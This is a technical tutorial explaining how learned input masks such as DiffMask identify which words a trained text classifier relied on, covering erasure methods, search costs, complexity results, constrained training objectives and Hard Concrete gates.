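# Explaining a trained model's prediction with learned input masks

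## Explaining a prediction by removing inputs

A neural network that classifies text outputs a label and a probability, but not which words the label depended on. One family of methods looks for those words by deleting part of the input, running the network again and checking whether the answer changes. A learned input mask automates the deletion with a second, much smaller network, called the probe, which predicts whether each word can be removed. The probe is trained to remove as many words as possible while keeping the classifier's output close to the original, so nobody has to label the words by hand. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind for language models, called DiffMask, short for differentiable masking. Explanation by removal is older than DiffMask, and a nine-word review is enough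 to show its difficulties.

### A classifier and its parts

A classifier that judges whether a restaurant review is positive or negative first cuts the text into input tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position. Hidden states mix information from different positions, so the hidden state at "good" can differ between "not good" and "very good". A final step turns hidden states into a probability for each label. The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the output is f(x). The model is already trained when we explain its prediction, so f stays fixed throughout.

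An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. Attributions usually appear as heatmaps, with high-scoring words in darker shades.

A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent the model. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that reviews naming a certain restaurant chain tend to be bad, and now marks down any review that names it. A heatmap that highlights "cold soup" in such a review is plausible, meaning that it looks right to people, while one that highlights the chain's name is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues do not grade explanations against human annotations. Annotators can mark the words that matter for the task, but they cannot see which words the model relied on. Explanations are most needed when these words differ, because a defective model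 usually does not behave as people do.

### Enough for the output, or needed for it

Erasure is explanation by removing inputs and seeing whether the output changes. Let S be a set of token positions, and let x_S be the text with only those tokens kept and some neutral stand-in at every other position. S is a sufficient set if the output on x_S differs from the output on x by no more than a chosen margin m:

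D(f(x), f(x_S)) ≤ m,

where D is some measure of the distance between two outputs. The full text always passes this test, so sufficiency alone explains nothing. The interesting object is the smallest sufficient set, the one with the fewest tokens. (The choice of stand-in matters a good deal in practice. For now, assume that someone has fixed it.)

Being enough for the output is different from being needed for it. A set of tokens is needed if the output changes once those tokens are gone, which is the same as saying that the remaining tokens are not enough. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measure both properties with a single subtraction:

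f(x)_ŷ − f(Replace(x, e))_ŷ.

Here ŷ is the label the model predicts for the full text, e is a list with a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each token to replace, and Replace makes the replacements. For Sufficiency, e keeps only the tokens that the explanation picked out, which make up 5% to 50% of the text, and a small drop is good. For Comprehensiveness, e replaces those tokens and keeps the other 50% to 95%, and a large drop is good.

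This invented review shows how much the two can differ: "The soup was delicious and the waiter was charming." Suppose the model responds only to "delicious" and "charming", as follows.

| Positive words kept | Probability of "positive" | Drop from the full review |
|---|---|---|
| "delicious" and "charming" | 0.95 | none |
| "delicious" only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "charming" only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.45 |

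Removing one word at a time gives each positive word a score of 0.01, barely more than "soup" or "and". Those scores suggest that neither positive word matters, yet removing both lowers the output by 0.45 and leaves no clear prediction. The cause is saturation. Either positive word alone raises the output almost as far as it can go, so the other adds little. De Cao and colleagues name saturation as a reason that removing one input at a time can underestimate an input's contribution.

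The smallest sufficient set does only slightly better. With a margin of 0.02 it contains exactly one word, and the definition allows either "delicious" or "charming". Someone shown only "charming" would conclude that the food played no part in the verdict, and likewise for "delicious" and the service. The smallest needed set contains both words.

We cannot tell from the table which of the two words the model used. A model that reads both words and caps the total would produce these four probabilities, and so might one that stops after the first positive word. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of calling a word unused because the model could have reached the same output without it.

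### Searching for the set

Finding a small sufficient set requires choosing which deletions to try. The procedures differ mainly in how many times they run the model. We can compare them by counting the runs each needs for a text of 25 tokens, excluding the first run on the full text.

One-at-a-time removal, also known as leave-one-out, deletes a token, runs the model, records the drop, puts the token back and moves on to the next. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of token i as

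g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where y is the predicted label and x₋ᵢ is the text without token i. That takes 25 runs. The result is a list of scores, which still has to become a set somehow, usually by keeping the top few.

Greedy removal scores every token, deletes the one with the lowest score, and scores the remaining tokens again in the shortened text. It repeats this until the next deletion would change the output too much, and it never puts a token back. In the worst case, this takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 runs. On the restaurant review, greedy removal first deletes the tokens that score zero, which leaves "delicious charming", where each word scores 0.01. It then deletes one of the two, chosen by a tie-breaking rule. The remaining word's score rises from 0.01 to 0.44, so the search stops.

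Beam search keeps several shortened texts at each step, which reduces the risk that one bad early deletion spoils the result. Feng and colleagues used a beam of five. At each step, the search may delete any of the five least important words instead of only the least important one, and the beam narrows as the text gets short. Full leave-one-out scoring of every candidate would take at most five times as many model runs as greedy removal, or about 1,600. Feng and colleagues avoided most of these runs by estimating all the scores together from the dot product of each word's embedding with the gradient of the output. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and they report that it picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive version.

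Greedy and beam search both delete one input at a time, so they can miss a smaller set of inputs that preserves the prediction. For example, a model might output 0.95 for a review reduced to "great, not bad". Deleting "not" leaves "great, bad" and lowers the output to 0.60. Deleting "bad" leaves "great, not", which also lowers the output, and deleting "great" leaves only the faint praise of "not bad". Each deletion lowers the output too much, so the search stops at three words, even though "great" alone would have given 0.94.

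Exact search cannot get stuck, because it tries every subset. Each of the 25 tokens is either kept or removed, so there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 subsets. At a thousand runs a second, explaining one prediction takes a little over nine hours. With five more tokens, it takes about twelve days. Starting from the smallest subsets helps when the answer is small, because only 68,406 subsets have five tokens or fewer. In a text of 120 words, however, there are about 199 million subsets of that size. To get exact solutions for comparison, De Cao and colleagues used a small sentiment classifier with a single recurrent layer and kept to sentences of at most 25 words, which covered 54% of their data.

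Any comparison between such procedures has to give each one the same number of runs, as Hase and colleagues did, because a method can do better just by using more runs.

### What has been proved about the difficulty

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could find the smallest set without the enumeration. For neural networks in general, the theory says almost certainly not.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers yes-or-no inputs and a strict notion of sufficiency: the kept inputs must fix the output whatever values the other inputs take. It proves that the smallest sufficient set can be found in polynomial time for a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each kept input secures a separate share of the total, so one can take the largest shares first. For decision trees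 the problem is NP-complete, which means that proposed solutions are quick to check but nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). For networks with several layers the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe to be harder still. Even checking one proposed set is hard in such a network, because the check has to cover every possible combination of values for the other inputs.

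In practice, erasure uses a more lenient test that puts one fixed stand-in at each removed position, so checking a set takes a single run. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete under this test, even if only the predicted label has to stay the same. Their result applies to networks built from ReLU units, the common kind that pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. If the removed inputs take random values instead, and the label has to stay the same with high probability, the problem is even harder (NP^PP-hard).

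Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. Bassan and colleagues showed that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of inputs. Keeping the entire text is within a factor of n of any non-empty answer, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better result in the worst case than removing nothing.

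A weaker goal is to find a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such a set subset-minimal and distinguish it from a cardinally minimal set, which has the fewest inputs of all. Greedy removal would always find a subset-minimal set if keeping more inputs could never hurt. For a single prediction it can hurt, as "great, not bad" illustrates, and they proved that greedy removal does not always find one. For neural networks with a finite dataset supplying the replacement values, no polynomial-time algorithm always does, unless P = NP. The problem is easier when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour averaged over a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. The averaged score never falls when an input is added, so greedy removal works.

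These are all worst-case results. The proof for fixed stand-ins builds a network from a logic puzzle, and the problem may be far easier for a sentiment classifier trained on real reviews. Bassan, Eliav and Gur say that their theorems do not bear directly on how long heuristic methods take in practice. A heuristic may return a short set quickly, but the theorems rule out an efficient way to guarantee that no shorter one exists.

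### Erasing dimensions, words and phrases

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure at several levels of a network: single dimensions of the word vectors, hidden units, and whole words. For words they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, and compared three recurrent networks. If S is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the correct label, the importance of a word is the relative increase in S when the word disappears,

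(S without the word − S with it) / S with it,

averaged over the test sentences that contain the word. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but that version cannot exceed 1, and its tables list scores as high as 104.)

The score of 104 is for "masterpiece" in the bidirectional LSTM, the most accurate of the three models. The same word scored 32 in the one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues interpret this pattern as greater sensitivity to sentiment words, presumably because of the gates that control the flow of information in an LSTM. That may be right, but the ratio also increases with the model's initial confidence. A drop from 0.99 to 0.50 scores about 68, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 scores 0.36, so part of the gap could come from one model starting out more confident than another.

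Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. Deleting "bonehead" from the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped, as did deleting "revelatory" from a negative review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. Such scores are useful for finding errors. However, they measure a word's effect on the probability of the correct label, while an attribution usually explains the label the model chose, which may not be the correct one.

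The word vectors had the same kind of redundancy as the restaurant review. With one popular set of vectors, GloVe, a single dimension out of 50 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues deleted it and retrained, another dimension became dominant. They deleted both and retrained again, and performance did not drop. Both dimensions correlate with how common a word is, and the networks evidently got the same information from other dimensions. Because retraining changes the model, the experiment shows what information the task requires rather than what one fixed model uses.

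In their last experiment, which comes closest to a learned mask, Li and colleagues looked for the fewest words whose removal changes the predicted label. This tests whether the prediction needed those words. They called the exact solution intractable for long texts, so they trained a second network to delete words while the sentiment model stayed fixed. The second network used the sentiment model's representation of each word to decide whether to keep or remove it. It earned a reward of 1/|D| if removing the set of words D flipped the label and zero otherwise, so flipping the label by removing two words earned five times the reward of doing it with ten. An extra penalty for switching between keeping and removing favoured the removal of whole phrases over scattered words.

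The texts were TripAdvisor hotel reviews, about 120 words long on average, with separate ratings for value, rooms, service and location. In the samples that Li and colleagues print, the deleted words are mostly phrases about the aspect being rated. Explaining a bidirectional LSTM took more deletions than explaining a memory network, and the deletions sometimes included passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that the memory network was the better model. The evidence is a handful of printed reviews, and they did not measure how often the deletions matched the true smallest set.

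### Reducing a question to "did"

Feng and colleagues tested how few words are enough to preserve a model's prediction. They used beam search to delete the least important words for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking out a span of a passage. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They deleted words only from the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or image whole.

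Feng and colleagues report that removing words cut the mean length of the text from 11.5 words to 2.3 in SQuAD, from 7.5 to 1.5 in SNLI, and from 6.2 to 2.3 in VQA. For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model predicted the correct answer with probability 0.78. When only the word "did" was left, it still predicted the same answer, with probability 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested how people interpreted the reduced texts, using a sample of 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original text and another with the reduced text. In a separate test, workers saw the original beside two shortened versions of equal length, one from the reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose the better shortened version.

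| Task | Human score, original text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred the reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

By construction, the model's answers did not change. People's accuracy fell sharply except on the "neutral" hypotheses, perhaps because people naturally answer "neither" when the hypothesis is a meaningless fragment. Outside VQA, people could hardly tell the supposedly essential words from randomly chosen ones.

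Feng and colleagues blame the model more than the search. Networks trained in the usual way are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, and these networks had not been trained to be uncertain about fragments. Their clearest example is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a passage that describes two teams at two practice grounds. The search removed "Broncos" first, which made the question impossible for a person to answer, but the model still gave the same answer. The problem also extends beyond a single network. When they gave a different architecture 50 reduced SNLI hypotheses per class, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

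If overconfidence is the cause, training the model to be unsure about fragments should make the reduced inputs longer. Feng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model to spread its probability over many answers whenever it saw a reduced example. Accuracy on normal text barely changed. The mean length of a reduced SQuAD question rose from 2.27 words to 4.97, and one question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Human scores on the reduced questions also rose, from 31.72 to 51.61 in SQuAD and from 40.60% to 51.85% in VQA. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened text had no such effect. The smallest sufficient set therefore depends heavily on how a model treats fragments, which a user who enters only whole sentences would never see.

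The stopping rule also caused some of the damage, because it required only that the prediction stay the same. One SNLI hypothesis was reduced to the word "dancing", and this counted as a success even though the model's probability for its answer fell from 0.977 to 0.706. A rule that allowed the probability to move by at most 0.1 in either direction would have rejected both "dancing" and "did". It would still have accepted the reduction of the Broncos question to "Where did practice Super ?" SQuAD models give one probability for where the answer starts and another for where it ends, and neither moved by more than 0.04 at any point in that reduction.

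## The training objective: few inputs kept, little change in the output

Greedy and beam search start over on every text and can need hundreds of model runs each time. DiffMask does the heavy computation once, when it trains the probe on thousands of texts. After that, the probe needs only one run of the model to mark the words of a new text.

### One training step

Take the review "The soup was delicious and the waiter was charming" and the classifier that responds only to "delicious" and "charming". A training step on this review goes as follows.

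1. The classifier runs on the full review. Its output y is 0.95 for "positive", and the program stores this output along with the hidden states.
2. The probe takes the hidden states and outputs a mask z = (z₁, …, z₉). Suppose the mask keeps "soup", "delicious" and "waiter" and is zero elsewhere.
3. A baseline vector b, which training also adjusts, takes the place of each removed embedding: x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.
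4. The classifier runs again, on the masked review, and gives ŷ = f(x̂), here 0.94.
5. The program counts the kept words (three) and measures how far ŷ is from y.
6. An optimiser changes the probe and the baseline vector so as to lower both numbers. The classifier's weights stay as they were.

The last step needs gradients, so the mask has to change gradually as the probe changes. Because a yes-or-no decision would not allow this, DiffMask draws each mask value during training from a random gate that can be exactly zero and still pass a gradient back.

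None of these steps uses a human label, not even the review's correct sentiment. The target y comes from the classifier, and counting kept words takes no annotation. If the classifier wrongly classifies a positive review as negative, the probe learns to preserve the "negative" prediction, which is what someone investigating the error would want.

Training also takes a fairly modest amount of compute. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) applied the same idea to networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph, masking edges instead of words. They say that one step of their method, GraphMask, takes at most twice as much compute as an ordinary step with the model under study.

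### From a constraint to a multiplier

Removing words and preserving the output are conflicting aims. De Cao and colleagues make the first the objective and the second a constraint:

minimise Σₓ L₀(x) over φ and b, subject to D(y‖ŷ) ≤ m for every text x.

Here φ stands for the probe's parameters and L₀(x) is the number of non-zero mask values for text x. The inequality, called the fidelity constraint, is the earlier test for a sufficient set, with distance measured by a divergence D. L₀ counts the non-zero values instead of adding them up because a mask value of 0.01 still lets some information through. The margin must be above zero because, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out, the output is a smooth function of the input, so even a harmless replacement usually changes the output slightly.

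Gradient descent has no direct way to respect a hard limit like this one. The standard remedy is to move the constraint into the objective. For a single text, consider

L₀ + λ(D − m), with λ ≥ 0,

and imagine an opponent who chooses the multiplier λ to make this expression as large as possible. If D is above m, the opponent can raise λ without limit and the expression goes to infinity. If D is below m, the best the opponent can do is set λ to zero, which leaves only L₀. Choosing the mask with the lowest value against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original problem. DiffMask uses a relaxed version, which reverses the order of the two choices and shares one λ among all texts:

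max over λ, min over φ and b: Σₓ [L₀(x) + λ(D(y‖ŷ) − m)].

In practice, training alternates between small steps for the probe and small steps for λ. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is D − m, so the simplest update for λ is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − m)),

where η is the step size. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, use this rule to train networks under limits on their losses. With η = 0.1 and m = 0.5, a divergence of 0.9 raises λ from 4 to 4.04, while a divergence of 0.2 lowers it to 3.97.

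The value of λ determines how much divergence removing a word may add. Each removal lowers L₀ by 1 and raises the other term by λ times the added divergence, so it lowers the objective only if it adds less than 1/λ. This threshold is 0.25 at λ = 4 and 0.1 at λ = 10. λ rises when the constraint is violated, so fewer removals lower the objective, and falls when there is slack, so more of them do. The probe therefore tends to remove words until the change in the output reaches the margin.

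The two kinds of step need different learning rates. De Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for λ and 0.0003 for the probe, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that λ needed its own optimiser. Ramirez and colleagues note that λ often takes time to come down after the constraint is met, so the solution overshoots into the permitted region. For a mask, overshooting would mean keeping more words than the margin requires.

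Reversing the order of the choices can also have a drawback. For example, suppose a text has only three possible masks and m is 0.5.

| Words kept | Divergence | L₀ + λD at λ = 2 | at λ = 3 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 3.35 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The right answer is the two-word mask, the shortest one within the margin, but no value of λ gives it the lowest total. The empty mask has the lowest total when λ is below 3, the three-word mask does when λ is above 3, and the two tie at 3. Training could swing between the empty mask, which breaks the constraint, and the three-word mask, which keeps too much, with an average divergence near 0.5.

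This can happen whenever the problem is not convex, as is usual with neural networks. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) states generally that the best multiplier may determine only an average over several near-optimal solutions, with no proof that any one of them satisfies the constraint. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises violations quadratically. In the example, a penalty of 10(D − m)² on any excess over the margin gives totals of 3, 2 and 2.5, so the two-word mask is chosen. Their experiments are on fine-tuning language models, so whether an augmented Lagrangian would improve learned masks is an open question.

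### One multiplier for all texts

The constraint in DiffMask's original problem applies to every text separately, but the version that DiffMask trains on does not enforce it that way. With N texts and a single λ, the constraint terms add up to

Σₓ λ(Dₓ − m) = λN(average divergence − m).

Only the average divergence affects λ. If nine texts have a divergence of 0.05 and a tenth has 4.5, the average is 0.495, which is within a margin of 0.5, so λ does not rise. For the tenth text, however, the probability of a label the model was almost certain of has fallen to about 0.01. The mask for that text keeps too little of the input to reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain.

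One could give each text its own multiplier, as Ramirez and colleagues do for each training example. The multipliers then grow for examples whose loss stays high and shrink towards zero for easy ones. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) writes the multiplier as a function λ(z) of the data point z, which is equivalent. Hounie and colleagues report that, in three fine-tuning tasks, limiting the loss on each example rather than the average reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance.

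A known drawback of individual limits is that if one is impossible to meet, its multiplier grows without bound and can destabilise training. Masks are partly protected from this because keeping every word leaves the output almost unchanged. But all the texts share a single small probe, which may be unable to meet the limits for the hardest texts without keeping too much in the rest. Individual multipliers also exist only for the training texts, so they don't guarantee that a new text will meet its limit. To check a new text, one can run the model on the masked input and see whether the divergence is within the margin.

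### How much change a margin allows

De Cao and colleagues measured the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(y‖ŷ) = Σ_c y_c ln(y_c / ŷ_c),

where y_c is the original probability of label c and ŷ_c is its probability on the masked input. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. They required a divergence below 0.5 for sentiment classification and below 1 for question answering. These limits are looser than they may sound. If a two-label output of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is

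0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

A confident prediction has turned into a coin toss, and it passes. The table gives some other cases.

| Output on the full text | Output on the masked text | Divergence in nats | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.001 | same |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.37 | tied |
| 0.60 and four times 0.10 | five times 0.20 | 0.38 | tied |
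| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.49 | changed |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.49 | tied |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.51 | no longer tied |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.58 | same |

With a margin of 0.5, the first five rows pass and the last two fail. The five-label case matters because De Cao and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has five classes from very negative to very positive. With five labels, an output that gives one label a probability of up to about 0.66 can become uniform and still pass, if the other four labels started out equal. With two labels, the limit is about 0.95.

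The margin is stricter for very confident predictions. If the original probability is close to 1, the divergence is close to −ln of the new probability, so a margin of 0.5 lets the probability fall to about 0.61 and a margin of 1 lets it fall to about 0.37. The divergence is also asymmetric. It is 0.37 nats when the model loses confidence, going from (0.9, 0.1) to an even split, and 0.51 nats when it gains confidence, going from an even split to (0.9, 0.1). The larger penalty for gaining confidence is useful when the fragments a mask leaves can make a model overconfident.

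Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a much tighter tolerance, 0.03, for all their tasks. With a KL divergence over two labels, this would let a probability of 0.9 fall only to about 0.81. But they chose the divergence to suit the type of output, so the two papers' tolerances are not strictly comparable.

For the restaurant review, the explanation depends on the margin. Removing both positive words takes the output from 0.95 to 0.50, a change of 0.49 nats. At a margin of 0.5 the smallest sufficient set is therefore empty, even though the model used both words. At 0.03 the set has one of the two words, and it has both only when the margin is below about 0.0009. In a real network nearly every word shifts the output a little, so a margin that small would probably keep most of the text, including words that barely mattered.

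It is harder to tell what a margin of 0.5 did in practice. De Cao and colleagues report that their sentiment model had an F1 score of 37.9% on full text and 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, so the masks evidently did not harm its performance on the task. But F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, so it can stay level while individual predictions change, as long as newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones.

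An alternative is to require only that the top label stay the same, as Feng and colleagues did in their beam search. That rule allows the fall from 0.98 to 0.51 in the last row of the table, but not the fall from 0.90 to 0.43, which the 0.5 margin allows. Even a small margin lets the label change when the top two probabilities are close. For example, if the output goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.48, 0.52), the KL divergence is just under 0.03 nats.

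The two rules also differ in how they treat the labels below the top one. Suppose a model gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for entailment, neutral and contradiction on the full text, and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) on the masked text. The top label and its probability are unchanged, but the divergence is 0.88 nats. Preserving the whole distribution keeps the words that made "neutral" a serious candidate, while preserving only the top label allows the mask to remove them. Someone who wants to know why the model was unsure needs these words, but they may distract someone who only wants to know why it answered "entailment". A method can impose both rules, and with a margin as loose as 0.5 there is a good case for adding the top-label rule.

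### Fixed penalties and fixed budgets

One could skip the constraint, choose λ by hand and minimise L₀ + λD. This would make no difference to the probe once λ had settled, because the term −λm does not depend on the mask. But a person would have to choose λ instead of the margin. A margin in nats can be checked against examples like those in the table before training begins, whereas the effect of setting λ to 4 is hard to foresee.

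A fixed penalty also lets the output change more for long texts than for short ones. At λ = 4, any removal that adds less than 0.25 nats lowers the loss. In a long review, fifty removals might each add 0.02 nats, for a total of one nat. A constraint on that review alone would raise λ. DiffMask's shared multiplier only partly prevents the problem, because the output can still change more for long texts as long as the average stays within the margin.

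Another option is to always keep exactly k inputs, as in a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2018, which De Cao and colleagues contrast with DiffMask. The explanations are then easy to compare because they all have the same length, but no single k suits every text. With k = 3, the mask for the restaurant review has to include at least one word that the model ignored, while the mask for a long review with six separate complaints leaves out half of them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) uses a softer limit, penalizing length only beyond a preset number of words.

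The same Lagrangian method can enforce a budget if the objective and the constraint are swapped. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) looks for a few neurons whose replacement makes a language model favour a different next token. It optimises the change in the output subject to a constraint on the number of altered neurons. This suits asking how much a few changes can achieve. To find out how few words are enough for a given prediction, it makes more sense to limit the change in the output and minimise the number of words kept.

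### Rationale models

Learned masks have a close relative in rationale models, which select a few words and then predict from those words alone. The difference is that training changes the predictor as well. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together: a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts a rating from the selection. For each sampled selection, the cost is

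‖enc(z, x) − y*‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where y* is the correct rating and enc(z, x) is the encoder's prediction from the selected words. The λ₁ term penalises long selections, and the λ₂ term penalises switching between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. DiffMask's objective has no such term, so its masks can be scattered. Both weights are fixed in advance. Nobody marks the important words for the generator, but unlike DiffMask, the method needs the correct rating of every training text.

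Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews of about 145 words with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for the 13% of words with the most weight in an attention model.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, kept the two-network design but replaced the fixed weights with Lagrange multipliers, which let the user specify what share of the text to select. Their multiplier can become negative, so that selecting more words lowers the loss. This pushes the selection rate towards the target from both sides, whereas DiffMask's multiplier only enforces an upper limit. On the beer reviews, the model selected exactly the requested percentages,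 and its precision for palate was 89.8%, compared with 80.2% for the earlier method at the same length. However, when they tried the multipliers with the earlier method's yes-or-no gates, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

These precision scores compare selections with human annotations, so they measure plausibility. The argument for calling a rationale faithful is that the predictor never receives the unselected words, so they can affect the prediction only by influencing which words are selected. Withholding words can reduce accuracy. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model of Bastings and colleagues scored 45.84% on the test set with about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% for a model that used all of it.

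The assurance also covers only the new model. A rationale model trained on the same reviews as the classifier that marks down every review naming a certain restaurant chain might or might not learn to do the same. Either way, we could learn little about the classifier already in use from the new model's selections. DiffMask can examine that classifier directly because it doesn't change the weights. But the classifier then has to process masked texts that it was probably never trained on, whereas a rationale model's predictor is trained on such fragments throughout.

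## Gates that can be exactly zero and still be trained

Gradient descent trains the probe through many small changes to its parameters, using the derivative of the objective with respect to each one. The number of kept words gives no useful derivative. If the probe scores every word and keeps those with scores above zero, lowering the score of "waiter" from 1.2 to 1.1 leaves the word in the text, so neither the count nor the classifier's output changes. The derivative is zero at every score except zero, where the count jumps and has no derivative.

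Random decisions solve half of this problem. The probe outputs a probability πᵢ for each word, and the program keeps word i with that probability. The expected number of kept words is π₁ + … + πₙ, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. The other half is the change in the classifier's output, whose expected value is an average over every possible mask. Even the nine-word restaurant review has 512 possible masks. De Cao and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the gradient of this average from random masks. REINFORCE keeps every decision yes-or-no, while a continuous relaxation also allows values in between.

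### Learning from the cost of random masks

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, rests on the identity

∇E[C(z)] = E[C(z) ∇log p(z)],

where z is a random mask, p(z) is its probability and C(z) is its cost. Let a word's gate open with probability π = σ(γ), where γ is a number that the probe outputs and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function. The derivative of log p(z) with respect to γ is then z − π, with z = 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. A single random mask therefore gives the estimate C(z)(z − π). This uses the cost but not its gradient, so it would work even with a classifier that one can run but not differentiate.

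The weakness of REINFORCE is that its gradient estimates are noisy. In the restaurant review, suppose that "delicious" and "charming" each have a probability of 0.5 of being kept. The expected count doesn't need to be estimated, so the loss here is only the divergence term, 4D (λ = 4). It is 1.98 when both words are removed and nearly zero otherwise. The table gives the estimates for the gate on "delicious". For the last column, the average loss (0.495) is first subtracted from each loss, a standard correction that reduces noise without changing the average estimate.

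| "delicious" | "charming" | Cost | Estimate | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| kept | removed | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| removed | kept | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| removed | removed | 1.98 | −0.99 | −0.74 |

Both columns average −0.25, the true gradient, so raising γ lowers the expected cost. But three masks in four give an estimate of zero without the correction, and one in four gives the wrong sign with it. The estimate for "delicious" also depends on whether the mask keeps "charming", because both gates share one cost. In a 25-word sentence, the other 24 gates all add this kind of noise.

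Stronger corrections can reduce the noise further, but they need auxiliary models or several runs of the network, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*.

### From uniform noise to a gate

Louizos and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a count of non-zero weights when they wanted to prune neural networks during training. They used a random gate called the Hard Concrete, which multiplies a weight or a whole neuron. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, these gates cut the number of inputs from 784 to 219, with a test error of 1.4%. DiffMask puts the same kind of gate on words and uses the probe to compute γ for each word. The program produces a mask value in four steps.

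1. It draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes log u − log(1 − u) + γ. This number is positive with probability σ(γ), so opening the gate whenever it is positive would give the ordinary yes-or-no gate.
2. It divides the number by a temperature τ and applies the sigmoid: s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ)/τ). The distribution of s is the Binary Concrete. A low temperature pushes s towards 0 or 1, but s never reaches either.
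3. It stretches the interval from (0, 1) to (l, r), where l is below 0 and r is at least 1: s̄ = s(r − l) + l.
4. It clips the result: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)). Every negative value becomes exactly zero.

De Cao and colleagues set τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1, so the third step is s̄ = 1.2s − 0.2. With γ = 0, four draws of u give the following gates.

| u | s | s̄ | z | Derivative of z with respect to γ |
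|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.014 | −0.183 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.268 | 0.122 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 | just under 1 | 0.0001 |

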